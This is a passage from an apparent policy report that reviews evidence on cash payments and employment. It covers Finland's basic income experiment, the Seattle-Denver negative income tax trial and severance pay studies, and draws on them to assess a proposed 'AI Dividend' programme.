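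In December 2016, Kela drew 2,000 people at random from everyone aged 25 to 58 who had received the flat-rate benefit in November, apart from a few small excluded groups. The other 173,222 became the control group. Nobody could decline, and Kela stopped the payments early for fewer than 100 people, for reasons such as moving abroad or starting a pension. The researchers followed both groups through official registers of jobs, taxes and benefits, so they lost track of almost nobody.

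### What changed for a recipient

Income hardly changed for a person without children or a job. The ordinary benefit came to €558 a month after Kela withheld 20 percent in tax, and the basic income was €560 tax-free.

The difference appeared when the person found work, because ordinary benefits shrink by 50 cents for every euro earned above €300 a month, while the basic income stayed the same. The table shows the effect of these rules for a single person with no children and no housing benefit.

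| Monthly wage | Total income on ordinary benefits | Total income on basic income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €558 | €560 | €2 |
| €300 | €858 | €860 | €2 |
| €1,000 | €1,278 | €1,560 | €282 |
| €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,560 | €560 |

*Before tax on wages.*

Under the ordinary rules, a person who takes a part-time job paying €1,000 earns €700 more than the allowance, so Kela cuts the €697 benefit by €350. That leaves €347, or €278 after tax. The job therefore raises the person's income by €720, compared with €1,000 under the basic income. A job paying €300 or less raises income by the same amount under both systems.

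Most people gained less than this, because they paid tax on their wages and many had children or received housing benefits. Verho and colleagues simulated the participation tax rate, the share of a new wage that a person loses to taxes and lower benefits. For a job paying €2,000 a month, the basic income reduced the average rate from 65.5 to 42.5 percent, so a typical worker would keep €1,150 of the wage instead of €690. For a job paying €1,000, the average rate fell from 53.1 to 41.3 percent.

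Recipients also no longer had to look for work or meet other conditions to receive the basic income. People on ordinary benefits must register with the employment office, agree on an employment plan and take part in programs such as training or work practice, and they can lose benefits if they refuse.

Parents were a partial exception. The ordinary benefit includes a supplement for children, but the basic income did not. Because of this supplement, the old benefit had been worth more than €560 for 42 percent of recipients. They could claim the difference, but only if they followed the usual job-search rules. For these parents, the experiment increased the reward for working without removing the conditions.

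### Employment in the first year

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Days employed, control group | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| Effect on days employed | +1.5 (−2.3 to +5.4) | +6.6 (+1.3 to +11.9) |
| Effect on yearly earnings | +€9 (−€280 to +€290) | +€295 (−€120 to +€710) |
| Effect on the share with any earnings | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.2) | +2.5 points (+0.5 to +4.4) |

*95 percent intervals in brackets. Those for earnings are calculated from the standard errors in Verho and colleagues.*

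The first-year confidence interval for days employed runs from about 5 percent less to 11 percent more than in the control group. This is narrow enough to rule out a large change in either direction, which the Long Beach surveys could not do. The count leaves out subsidized jobs and contracts with very low earnings. When the researchers included every unsubsidized job with any pay, the effect rose to 3.3 days but was still not statistically significant. Recipients may have done slightly more occasional work.

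### Why the second year is hard to read

On January 1, 2018, Finland introduced stricter rules for unemployed people, known as the activation model. Anyone who had not worked at least 18 hours or spent five days in an employment program over three months lost 4.65 percent of their benefit for the next three months. The rule applied to the control group's whole benefit, but for basic income recipients it applied only to any benefit they claimed on top of the €560.

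From then on, the two groups differed in more than the basic income, and it is unclear whether the new rule made the measured effect too large or too small. The true effect of the basic income was larger than 6.6 days if the rule led people in the control group to take a few hours of work, and smaller if it led them into programs that left less time for job hunting. The control group spent less time in programs in 2018 than in 2017, so there was no obvious rush into them. Verho and colleagues add that the public debate about the rule drew attention to the rewards for working, which were much greater for recipients of the basic income.

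Another possibility is that the basic income took a year to have an effect. Finding work takes time, and some recipients may not have believed at first that they could keep the money. But the gap between the groups opened around the time the rules changed, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Accounts of the experiment disagree partly because they focus on different periods. The main outcome in the pre-analysis plan was days employed between November 2017 and October 2018, according to *Evaluation of the experiment* by Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues. The estimate for that period, which includes 10 months of the new rules, is an increase of six days. Verho and colleagues instead emphasize 2017. This departs from the plan but is a sensible response to a reform that nobody had foreseen when the experiment began.

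The later records do not settle the matter. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, 2026) reports that recipients were 2.8 percentage points more likely than controls to be employed at the end of the year during the experiment, but no more likely in 2019 and 2020. The gap could have closed because the basic income ended or because the activation model applied to both groups in the same way from January 2019. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health announced that the model would be abolished from the start of 2020.

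### Most recipients kept going to the employment office

Critics of unconditional cash might expect people to stop looking for work once nobody makes them. Verho and colleagues cite studies that give this worry some support. In those studies, unemployed people left benefits faster just before a compulsory program was due to start, apparently to avoid it, and they would lose that incentive if the program were no longer compulsory.

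Recipients in Finland made surprisingly little use of their freedom to skip employment plans and programs. In 2017, about 65 percent of them prepared an employment plan, compared with 70 percent of the control group. They spent an average of 97 days in employment programs, only 12.5 days fewer than the control group. A year into the experiment, nearly half were still claiming unemployment benefits, even though those without children had almost nothing to gain from the basic benefit itself.

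Verho and colleagues think money is the main reason. People in employment programs could get €9 a day for expenses and sometimes a further supplement, which together raised the average participant's benefits by about 14 percent. Parents also stood to lose the child supplement if they stopped claiming. The researchers also suggest that claiming online had become so easy that people kept doing it out of habit. Official advice may have contributed, since Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020) tells recipients to stay registered as jobseekers and apply for unemployment benefits.

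This makes the experiment a weaker test of removing job-search duties than its design suggests. Employment did not fall, but many recipients kept doing what the duties had required. In principle, the greater reward for working could also have raised employment while the lack of conditions lowered it, leaving an average effect near zero. Verho and colleagues doubt this because so few people left the services. They are probably right about the average, but some of those who did leave may have searched less, and the experiment cannot isolate them.

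### Why keeping the benefit did not lead to more work

The larger puzzle is that a much better reward for working had so little effect. In the 1990s, Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project offered long-term welfare recipients, mostly single mothers, a temporary earnings supplement if they took full-time jobs. Verho and colleagues calculate that if the Finns had responded as strongly, their employment would have risen by about 25 percent, or about 12 days a year, which is more than double the upper limit of the first-year interval.

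The difference may be due to which jobs each program rewarded most. The Canadian supplement was most generous for low-paid full-time work, whereas a Finnish recipient needed to earn at least €1,700 a month to get the full gain of €560. That is a low full-time wage in Finland, but someone who had hardly worked in years may not have been able to earn it.

Another Finnish reform supports this explanation. *Combining Part-time Work and Social Benefits* (Kalin, Kyyrä and Matikka, 2026) studies a 2015 change that let people earn up to €300 a month without losing any housing allowance. It compares unemployed people who received the allowance with those whose households did not qualify. Among people on the flat-rate unemployment benefit, the share working part-time rose by 4.1 percentage points, or about a third. Full-time work over the following year also rose, by about five days, so part-time jobs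 do not seem to have replaced full-time ones. The study did not use a lottery, but the two groups had followed similar trends before the reform.

The 2015 reform raised the reward for small jobs that people on the flat-rate benefit could get. The basic income left that reward almost unchanged, because the €300 allowances already existed. Letting people keep benefits while they work can therefore affect work, but the effect depends on which jobs become more worthwhile. The policy may also change the kind of work people do more than the amount. Kalin and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in Washington State that let people on unemployment insurance keep more of their benefit while working part-time. Part-time work increased, but people stayed on benefits longer, and the total amount of work hardly changed.

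Finnish recipients whose incentives to work improved more did not consistently work more. The third of recipients whose reward for full-time work improved most worked 1.8 days less than controls in 2017, while the third whose reward improved least worked 3.0 days more. Recipients in couples with children worked 8.2 days more than controls, although the basic income improved their incentives less than those of childless people. None of these first-year results is statistically significant. Hämäläinen and Verho, in *Design and Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, also find that employment improved only for couples with children, but with so many possible subgroups, this could be chance.

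Kari Hämäläinen concludes in *Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, 2020) that some people may have faced obstacles that neither money nor fewer rules could remove. The same release describes interviews with 81 recipients. Those who had been active before the experiment often did more, including volunteering and caring for relatives, but those already in serious difficulty did not find that the basic income solved their problems. A few felt pressure to find a job because they were in the experiment. The interviewers had invited 988 recipients, so the 81 who took part may not be typical.

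### Better well-being, according to a small share of participants

Recipients were more positive than controls in a telephone survey at the end of 2018. Nordic Labour Journal's *Basic income made Finns happier* reported preliminary results in which 55 percent of recipients said they were in good health, compared with 46 percent of controls, and 42 percent of recipients felt financially secure, compared with 30 percent of controls. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer (2025) reanalyzed the survey in *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health* and found poor mental health among 16 percent of recipients and 24 percent of controls. The adjusted difference was 8 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 12.

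The interval does not account for the survey's main weakness, which is that only 31 percent of the recipients and 20 percent of the controls whom interviewers tried to reach took part. People with a foreign first language made up a quarter of both groups but only 13 percent of the recipients and 10 percent of the controls who answered. Jauhiainen and colleagues gave more weight to answers from underrepresented kinds of people, but they could not correct for differences in mood or health that no register records. They also had no survey from before the experiment. Suppose 16 percent of people in each group had poor mental health. If controls with poor mental health were 1.7 times as likely to answer as other controls, the survey would still have shown 24 percent among controls. Jauhiainen and colleagues sensibly avoid claiming that the basic income caused the difference.

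Medical records provide better evidence because they cover people who ignored the survey. *Health effects of cash transfers* (Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho, 2025) finds that the experiment reduced the use of psychiatric drugs by 8 to 11 percent. Salokangas and colleagues report that the share of people with a psychiatric visit in primary care fell by 1.5 percentage points, from 6.6 percent. Use of other medicines did not fall in the same way, which suggests that people had not simply lost touch with their doctors. The improvement in mental health was therefore probably real, even if the survey exaggerates it. It largely faded after the payments ended.

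Hämäläinen and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to higher income, since most recipients kept claiming benefits and following the rules. I am less sure, because someone who still goes to every appointment at the employment office may worry less if missing one no longer puts their rent money at risk.

### How little extra money there was

Average income rose by 9 to 11 percent, according to Hämäläinen and colleagues. Part of the increase was due to timing, because in January 2017 nearly all recipients got both their first basic income payment and the benefits they were owed for December. The rest came from people who worked and kept the €560. Salokangas and colleagues put the average gain in disposable income at about €1,550 a year, or €130 a month, with most of it going to people with jobs. Recipients who found work had €5,900 more than controls, while those who stayed unemployed had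 about the same income as the control group.

A jobless recipient in Finland therefore had almost no extra money to live on while waiting for a better offer. Until recipients found a job, there was almost no income effect, the tendency of people to work less when they have more money. So the Finnish results do not contradict the OpenResearch trial, in which people received an extra $950 a month whether or not they worked and spent longer out of work. The Finnish results also do not prove that unemployed people return to work just as quickly when they receive generous payments.

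The AI Dividend adds up to $1,000 a month to whatever a person already has, so it makes a jobless recipient better off. OpenResearch's study is better evidence on the effect of that extra money, while Finland's is more useful for judging whether the payments should continue after a recipient finds a job. The Finnish experiment removed a penalty for working that averaged 23 percent of a low full-time wage, but few additional people went to work in the first year. Continuing the payments would still be fairer to people who find jobs quickly, but it probably would not raise employment much by itself. Recipients with recent work experience and better job prospects might respond more than Finland's long-term unemployed did.

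The Finnish results also give some reason to keep the AI Dividend's mentoring voluntary. Most recipients kept using employment services even though they could have stopped without losing the basic income, but many received extra money for taking part in programs. The AI Dividend does not appear to pay people for attending mentoring. It also cannot waive the rules of other programs, so a recipient who also draws unemployment insurance must still search for work.

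## Seattle and Denver: guaranteed income with counseling and paid training

The Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment of the 1970s tested whether employment services helped people. The Finnish experiment, which left people free to use such services or ignore them, did not test this. In Seattle and Denver, separate lotteries decided which families would receive a guaranteed income and which would be offered job counseling and money for training. Families with the guaranteed income worked less while it lasted. The training money led people to spend a little longer in school but did not raise their later earnings.

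### How the payments worked

The guaranteed income was a negative income tax, so the payment shrank as a family earned more:

payment = guarantee − tax rate × earnings

The guarantee is what a family receives if it earns nothing, and the tax rate is the share of each dollar earned that the program takes back. *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song 2017) gives the example of a family with a guarantee of $22,200 a year and a tax rate of 50 percent, in 2013 dollars. If the family earns $10,000, the program deducts $5,000 and pays $17,200, for a total income of $27,200. Payments stop when earnings reach $44,400. At a tax rate of 70 percent, the same family would receive $15,200, and payments would stop at earnings of about $31,700.

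At the 50 percent rate, the $10,000 job makes the family only $5,000 better off, so the substitution effect, like the income effect, discourages work.

Families in the control group could still claim ordinary welfare, which also shrank as they earned more. The experiment therefore compared a generous system of aid with a less generous one.

### Eleven plans and four offers of help

About 4,800 families took part in the experiment, which began in Seattle in 1970 and in Denver a year later. *Digest of the Social Experiments* (Greenberg and Shroder, 1991) summarizes the final report by SRI International, the research firm that evaluated it. Families qualified if they earned less than $9,000 a year with one worker or $11,000 with two, in 1971 dollars. Couples could join with or without children, but single adults needed a child at home.

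The organizers tested 11 combinations of guarantees, set at 95, 120 or 140 percent of the poverty line, and tax rates, which started at 50, 70 or 80 percent. Most families had a three-year plan and the rest a five-year plan, except for a small group in Denver. In that group's third year, the organizers told the families without warning that their payments would continue for 20 years. Greenberg and Shroder count 93 such families, while Price and Song count about 150 and add that the payments did not last that long.

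The four counseling and training options were no help, free counseling, counseling with half of training costs paid, and counseling with all training costs paid.

| Families | No counseling | Counseling, with or without training money |
|---|---|---|
| No guaranteed income | 1,041 | 1,012 |
| Guaranteed income | 946 | 1,801 |

This design let the evaluators separate the effect of the cash from that of the services, which is difficult in the AI Dividend. But 11 plans and a control group, each combined with four offers of help, made 48 groups averaging only 100 families each. Greenberg and Shroder complain that this wasted much of the advantage of the large sample. The organizers also placed poorer families more often in the less generous plans, so differences in results between the plans partly reflect differences between the families.

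### Longer spells out of work

| Effect of the guaranteed income in the second year | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in the year | −9% | −21% | −14% |
| Weeks worked in the year | −7% | −19% | −14% |
| Chance of working at all in the year | −7% | −19% | −11% |
| Earnings | −8% | −20% | −16% |

*Percentages of the control group's level, not percentage points.*

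Weeks worked fell almost as much as hours, so most of the reduction came from weeks without any job. The evaluators concluded that the program mainly lengthened spells of unemployment rather than shortening the working week. OpenResearch found much the same pattern half a century later.

The longer spells do not seem to have led to better jobs. In their *Online Appendix for “The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance”* (2025), Price and Song compare the last jobs recorded after the payments ended for people from three-year plans and for the control group. The former recipients' jobs required slightly less reasoning, math and language, by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. The data cover only people with a recorded occupation, and the researchers compared many job characteristics, so some differences could be due to chance. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that cash lets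 people hold out for a better job.

Lower earnings offset much of the extra money. In a survey for the conference volume *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* (Munnell, 1986), Gary Burtless calculates that two-parent families received about $2,700 a year more in benefits than the control group, in 1985 dollars. Husbands and wives together reported earning almost $1,800 less, so the payments raised their income by only about $900. They lost about 66 cents of earnings for each extra dollar of benefits, while OpenResearch's households lost 28 cents of other income. Unreported earnings and the tax on earnings probably each explain part of the difference.

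Burtless also averages the results of all four American experiments with a negative income tax. Husbands worked 7 percent fewer hours, and wives and single mothers 17 percent fewer. More than half the weight in these averages comes from Seattle and Denver. The other three experiments took place in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, and in Gary, Indiana. They were smaller and generally paid less, and many of their estimates could be due to chance. Canada's government cancelled a fifth experiment before researchers had analyzed most of the data, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024).

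Politicians paid at least as much attention to a finding about marriage. In the first three years, 28 percent of black couples with the guaranteed income broke up, compared with 21 percent of black controls. Among white couples the figures were 20 and 15 percent. Glen Cain reanalyzed the data for the conference volume, using all five years and only couples with children, and found small and inconsistent effects. Breakups clearly increased only among black couples who had both the payments and the training program. Nancy Tuma, one of the original researchers, replied that Cain had divided the sample into groups too small to show a real effect.

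### Five years of payments compared with three

People with five-year plans reduced their work more than people with three-year plans.

| Reduction in hours | Three-year plans, second year | Five-year plans, at the peak | Time to reach 90% of the full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 7% | 13% | 2.4 years |
| Wives | 14% | 27% | 3.6 years |
| Single mothers | 13% | 32% | 4.5 years |

The longer plans show a larger effect partly because people had more time to respond. But at the same point after enrollment, such as two years, husbands and wives with five-year plans had also reduced their work more than those with three-year plans. Both groups had received payments for equally long by then, so their expectations must have mattered too. A family that expects five years of payments is richer than one that expects three, and losing touch with the job market is less risky when the money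 will last. Single mothers' response at a given point did not clearly depend on the length of the plan.

In principle, a short plan can also exaggerate the effect on work. Burtless compares a temporary negative income tax to a sale on leisure. A family loses less income by taking time off while the program is taxing its earnings, so people who want a few months at home have a reason to take them before the plan ends. Under a permanent program, they would have no reason to hurry. Women in particular seem to have responded more strongly to the tax rate in the three-year plans than in the five-year ones.

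A flat payment does not make time off temporarily cheaper, because recipients lose the same wages for a month off during the program as they would afterward. Short pilots with flat payments therefore probably understate how much people would cut back on work under a permanent program. If the AI Dividend's payments shrink as recipients earn more, the pilot could either understate or overstate that reduction.

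Like OpenResearch's results, these suggest that six to 12 months of payments will reduce work less than several years would. But applying the Seattle and Denver figures to people who are already unemployed would be risky. About two thirds of the adults in the families Price and Song studied had earned something in the nine months before the experiment. Many of them would have had to leave or lose a job before they could spend more time out of work. An unemployed person can respond from the first payment by sending fewer applications, so keeping a program short may do less to prevent longer unemployment than to prevent quitting.

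Price and Song report few significant differences between the families with the 20-year promise and the others. The 20-year families should be the best guide to a permanent program, but there were so few of them that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. They had also started on a shorter plan, and some may have doubted the new promise.

### What counseling and training money did

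*Policy Lessons from Three Labor Market Experiments* (Burtless and Haveman, 1984) describes the counseling as a voluntary, structured course that helped people choose a strategy for work or training. The counseling was "nondirective," meaning counselors gave information but did not encourage any particular plan. People with training money could spend it on any course at least loosely related to their job prospects.

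When the Seattle and Denver experiment paid the full cost of training, over a third of husbands and wives and nearly half of single mothers used the subsidy. When it paid half, about a fifth of husbands and wives and about a third of single mothers did. Most of them took academic courses, for example at community colleges, rather than technical training, and much of the money paid for schooling they would have got anyway.

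Counseling alone did not significantly increase schooling, and paying half of training costs increased it significantly only for single mothers. Paying all of the costs added between 0.11 and 0.27 years of schooling on average. Burtless and Haveman put the increase at about half an academic quarter for men and 1 to 1.5 quarters for women.

Earnings fell in the first year, as the evaluators had expected, because people in class have less time to work. Unexpectedly, earnings did not recover. Burtless and Haveman found no consistent gain in any part of the six years of data. According to Greenberg and Shroder, all statistically significant later effects on husbands and wives were negative. Single mothers seemed to earn more after counseling alone but less when they also had training money, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

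One of the worst results was for husbands who had been unemployed or had very low family incomes before the experiment. Those offered only counseling earned $1,600 to $1,700 less than similar controls in the year after the five-year experiment ended. Like the AI Dividend's recipients, these men were out of work or short of money, but their education and occupations were different. The evaluators found the result by dividing the sample into many subgroups, so it may exaggerate the harm.

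*The Counseling and Training Subsidy Treatments* (Hall, 1980) reports that the organizers had also hoped the services would limit the expected fall in work. In the short term, the services made the fall larger. The cash did not seem to make the training more useful either, since the services had similar effects on families with and without the guaranteed income. Some families in Seattle and Denver had the money and time that Salazar argues people need to build new skills, as well as free tuition, and still did not earn more afterward.

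### Why the schooling did not pay

The evaluators believed that nondirective counseling had led some people into overly ambitious academic programs, which they either did not finish or could not use in the job market. This could explain why husbands and wives with training money did badly. It is a weaker explanation for the men who were offered only counseling, because counseling alone did not noticeably increase schooling. The evaluators had no interviews with participants or counselors that might have shown what went wrong.

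Burtless and Haveman suggest that people got too little extra schooling, and that it had too little to do with the jobs open to them. The small amount of schooling could by itself explain why no gain appeared, but not why some people earned less. Even if a full year of school raised earnings by 10 percent, 0.11 to 0.27 years would raise them by only 1 to 3 percent, which would be hard to detect.

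Their other explanation is that the job market was weak and generally getting worse, so people may have lost more by giving up work experience than they gained from a course. Seattle had a serious recession in the early 1970s, and the organizers had added Denver because unemployment there was low. Separate results for the two cities would help test this explanation, but Burtless and Haveman do not give any. Greenberg and Shroder add that other studies from the 1970s also found that schooling did little for earnings, so the result may be specific to that decade.

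Newer evidence suggests that the kind of training matters a lot. Leung and Pei (2023) find that unemployed workers in Ohio who enrolled in postsecondary education earned about 6 percent more after three to four years than similar workers who did not, though those who enrolled may also have been more motivated. Andersson, Holzer and colleagues find in *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* that a later federal program moderately helped disadvantaged adults in two states but did not help laid-off workers.

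A randomized trial found a much larger gain from a full-time, year-long program that prepared low-income people aged 18 to 24 for jobs in information technology and finance. In the seventh year, participants earned 30 percent more than the control group, according to a summary of training research in *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2026). The program chose fields where employers were hiring, while the Seattle and Denver families chose their own. Demand for entry-level tech workers may be much weaker now than it was for those trainees.

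### Under-reported earnings, dropouts and old data

Families with the guaranteed income had a reason to hide earnings, because each dollar they reported reduced their payment. Burtless describes how researchers checked the families' answers against employers' reports to the unemployment insurance system. The estimates for husbands and single mothers were probably only slightly too large, but the reduction in wives' earnings nearly disappeared in the employers' reports. The 20 percent fall in the table is therefore unreliable. Price and Song report that correcting for underreporting lowers the estimated average loss of earnings per adult from $1,600 to $1,000 a year, in 2013 dollars.

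Under-reporting is less likely to explain the disappointing training results. About 1,000 families received the services without the guaranteed income, so they had no payment from the experiment that they could protect by hiding their earnings.

In the first 30 months, 20 percent of husbands and 15 percent of wives and single parents left the study, according to California State University Long Beach's *PPA 696--Research Methods*, a teaching summary of the government's overview. Dropout was much lower than in Compton, where half the households missed the main survey, but far higher than in OpenResearch's study. Later studies cited by Price and Song conclude that dropout does not overturn the finding that people worked less.

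The Seattle experiment may have a more serious flaw. Before the payments began, adults in the treatment group earned about $1,400 a year less than similar adults in the control group. Chance could have produced this gap but probably did not. Different kinds of families may have refused to join each group after learning their assignment. Denver had no such gap. Price and Song adjust for earlier earnings and find similar long-term effects when they analyze Denver alone, though with more uncertainty.

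The reduction in work mostly vanished within a year of the last payment, except among single mothers. But when Price and Song matched about half of the participants from families with two or more children to Social Security records, they found that former recipients earned an average of $1,800 a year less in the following decades. Most of the gap appeared between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests earlier retirement. Recipients may have saved some of the money, lost work experience or come to value free time more, but the data don't show which. A few months of flat payments would probably have a much smaller effect, if any.

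The participants were also very different from today's tech workers. Nearly half of the adults in Price and Song's sample had not finished 12 years of school, and only 2.5 percent had finished college. Wives' work has changed so much since the 1970s that the response of wives in the experiment is an especially poor guide to how wives would respond today.

### Mentoring on a real project

Like the Seattle and Denver program, the AI Dividend gives people money to live on and helps them choose a direction, with the expectation that new skills will lead to better work. Both risk drawing people away from the job search and into training that employers may not value. An AI Dividend recipient who spends six months learning to build software could end up in the same position as someone in the earlier program who took an unsuitable college course.

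Counselors in Seattle and Denver discussed plans with participants, who then went to ordinary classes. Grey is instead building his chatbot with help from experienced engineers. If it attracts users, he will have something to show an employer that a counseling course could not provide. The experiment did not test project mentoring, so its poor results do not show that such mentoring will fail.

The National Supported Work Demonstration, a program of the late 1970s that Burtless and Haveman also review, came closer. It gave people with severe employment problems about a year of paid work in small, closely supervised crews, with gradually rising demands. They repaired houses, built furniture and ran day care centers, and the program sold some of what they produced. In a randomized trial of about 6,600 people, mothers who had been on welfare for a long time worked and earned more during the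 program and afterward. Former drug addicts also gained, but former prisoners and young school dropouts showed no clear lasting benefit. Many of the dropouts may not have needed the program, since 80 to 90 percent of those in the control group had a job at some point during the study.

Supported Work paid wages for real jobs and fired 30 percent of its participants for poor performance, while the AI Dividend does not appear to tie its payments to work. Its mentors could still be more directive than the Seattle and Denver counselors, for example by recommending healthcare or the skilled trades to some recipients, as Cort suggests. This might prevent the unrealistic choices that the evaluators blamed, but only if the mentors knew which jobs were likely to be available. Burtless and Haveman conclude that participants chose training no better than the specialists who ran ordinary job programs,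 which suggests that the specialists also chose poorly.

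## Severance pay in Austria: a lump sum at dismissal

An old Austrian rule on severance pay provides better evidence about people who have just lost a job than the Seattle and Denver experiment, which, like most trials of guaranteed income, chose families because their incomes were low. Employers owed two months' pay to workers they dismissed after at least three years, and the workers kept the money no matter how soon they found another job. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007), in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior*, used the rule to study more than half a million people who had lost their jobs. Those who qualified for the money found work more slowly, and their next jobs were little if any better.

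### A cutoff at three years

The rule covered most private-sector jobs that began between 1981 and the end of 2002, according to *Mitigating Mobility Frictions* (Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer, 2026), a later study of how far people go for their next job. The payment usually came with the last salary and was almost tax-free. It rose in steps to 12 months' pay after 25 years. Workers who quit or who lost their jobs before the three years were up got nothing.

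The researchers estimate how job finding changes with time in the job on each side of the 36-month cutoff for severance pay, and treat any jump at the cutoff as the effect of the money. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Someone who loses a job after 35 months is very similar to someone who loses it after 37, and the difference may depend only on when the employer happened to cut jobs. Comparing everyone who got severance pay with everyone who did not would be misleading, because people who stay in one job for a decade differ in many ways from people who leave within months.

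The three-year cutoff works almost like a lottery only if employers ignore it when they choose whom to dismiss and when. An employer could save two months' pay by dismissing a worker shortly before the cutoff. If many had done so, the people dismissed just short of three years would have included more of the workers whom employers most wanted to lose, and who might also struggle to find another job. Card and colleagues counted dismissals by time in the job and found no unusual rise just before three years. Workers' recorded characteristics, such as age and earlier wages, also changed smoothly across the cutoff.

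Austrian records do not show who quit, but people who quit had to wait four weeks for unemployment benefits. To exclude them, the researchers kept only people who began claiming within 28 days.

### Slower job finding

The severance payment lowered the job-finding rate by 8 to 12 percent. This rate is the chance that someone still out of work finds a job in a given week. If it were always 10 percent, people would take 10 weeks on average to find a job. At 9 percent, they would take about 11.

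Card and colleagues compared this with the effect of longer unemployment benefits. People who had worked at least three of the previous five years could draw benefits for 30 weeks instead of 20. Many had reached that total through earlier jobs, so the researchers could separate the effect of longer benefits from that of severance pay. The longer benefits lowered job finding by 5 to 9 percent during the first 20 weeks, before anyone had received extra money.

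Together, the two results show that the typical Austrian job seeker was short of cash but able to plan. Job seekers reacted to two months' pay, a tiny part of a lifetime's earnings, which they would hardly have done if they could freely borrow or draw on savings. They also reacted to benefits that were months away, so they were looking beyond the next payment.

The severance pay and the longer benefits each had at most a small effect on wages in the next job and on how long that job lasted.

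### Two reasons why benefits slow a job search

Economists had usually assumed that unemployment benefits slow people down because taking a job means losing the benefit. Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, argues that this is less than half of the explanation. An extra dollar of benefit puts a dollar in the pocket of someone without a job, and it also reduces what that person would gain by taking one. In his model, the two parts add up as follows:

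effect of a higher benefit on search = effect of extra cash − effect of a higher wage

The first term is the liquidity effect. People with ample savings can spend about as much out of work as in work, so extra cash doesn't make finding a job less urgent. For people with no savings, a dollar is worth most while they have no wage, so extra cash lets them search for longer. Unlike the ordinary income effect, which comes from being richer overall, the liquidity effect can be large even when the money barely changes someone's lifetime income.

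The second term is the incentive effect, a substitution effect that economists call moral hazard. It arises because people lose the benefit when they take a job. Severance pay has no incentive effect, since people keep it whether or not they find work. The AI Dividend would have none either if recipients kept their payments after finding a job.

Chetty tested the idea on American men who claimed unemployment benefits between 1985 and 2000. Half had less than about $130 in savings they could spend quickly, after subtracting unsecured debts. In the poorest quarter, 68 percent were still unemployed after 15 weeks in the places and years with higher benefits, compared with 55 percent where benefits were lower. In the next quarter, the figures were 70 and 63 percent. In the richer half, benefit levels made almost no difference.

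This pattern suggests a liquidity effect, but it might also arise because poorer men respond more strongly to incentives. Chetty therefore used surveys of 2,441 men who had lost their jobs, 471 of whom had received severance pay. Adjusted for how long the men had held their old jobs, 75 percent of those with severance pay were still unemployed after 10 weeks, compared with 68 percent of the others. The difference was concentrated among men who probably had little saved.

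He combines these sources to estimate the two shares. Severance pay lowered job finding at the start of a search by about 21 percent. The average payment was worth 21.4 weeks of benefits, so he scales the effect up to 25 percent to match the usual 26 weeks. He calculates that doubling unemployment benefits would lower job finding by about 41 percent. Cash alone therefore accounts for roughly 60 percent of the slowdown, and the incentive effect accounts for the other 40 percent.

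The 60 percent figure is rough. The same formula gives about 49 percent with his simpler estimate of the severance effect, which adjusts only for time in the job. Employers also did not offer severance pay at random, and those who offered it may have employed specialists who take longer to find a suitable job with or without it. The Austrian cutoff largely avoids that problem, so we can be much more confident that a liquidity effect exists than about its exact share.

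### Why a longer search can be worth paying for

A person with no savings may accept a job mainly because the rent is due. If cash lets that person wait, the delay is a benefit of the program and should not be counted as a failure. That reasoning doesn't apply to the incentive effect, where someone puts off taking a job they would gladly accept if it did not end their benefit, and other people pay for the delay. Weighing the two effects, Chetty concludes that unemployment benefits should replace slightly more than half of a worker's old wage.

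This argument does not require the next job to be better, because waiting may spare people some hardship. The Austrian results, like OpenResearch's, give little support to the hope that people will hold out for better jobs. A very small gain could still have made up for the lost pay, since one extra week without pay costs about 1 percent of two years' wages, which a 1 percent raise would cover in a job lasting two years. But severance pay did not put people into clearly better careers in Austria, which weakens the case for a program that expects cash to do so.

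### What studies in other countries found

The finding that severance pay slows the return to work has held up well. In Norway, an agreement between unions and employers gives long-serving workers a lump sum if they lose their jobs after turning 50. *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search*, by Basten, Fagereng and Telle, compared men just above that age with men just below it. The payment was worth about 1.2 months of typical after-tax earnings and kept recipients out of work for about a month longer. The published version (2014) finds that it lowered the share back in work after a year by about eight percentage points.

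That is a strong response, given that Austrian unemployment insurance replaced 62 percent of earnings for up to two years. Basten and colleagues considered whether people were more willing to spend a windfall than their own savings. If that explained the effect, it should have been similar for rich and poor, but it was smaller for men with more money in the bank.

The evidence on job quality is more mixed. *Lump sum severance grants and the duration of unemployment* (2018), which uses a similar age rule in Sweden, finds longer unemployment and no effect on the quality of later jobs. *The employment effects of lump-sum and contingent job insurance policies* (Britto, 2022) finds that in Brazil, a lump sum worth 15 days' pay kept people out of formal jobs for 1.9 weeks longer and lowered monthly earnings in the next job by 1.6 percent. Some of these people may have been working informally, which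 would make the true time out of work shorter.

Britto also studied an extra month of unemployment insurance. It delayed the return to formal work more than the lump sum did, but harmed later wages less. After three years, the two had reduced formal employment by about the same amount. So money that doesn't change the incentive to find work does not always harm careers less than a benefit that stops when someone finds a job.

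The best evidence that cash helps people find better jobs comes from the Netherlands. *Job Security and Liquid Wealth* (Figueiredo, Marie and Markiewicz, 2024) finds that displaced workers were 12 percent less likely to be in permanent employment within five years of losing a job. The drop was significantly smaller for those who qualified for a lump sum, mainly because of workers with little saved. Scrutinio (2019) finds that longer benefits in Italy made people slightly more likely to get a permanent contract, and that much of the initial gap in employment closed within four years. Studies that measure only pay may therefore miss gains in job security, but none of these results shows cash leading to much higher wages.

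#### Moving for work

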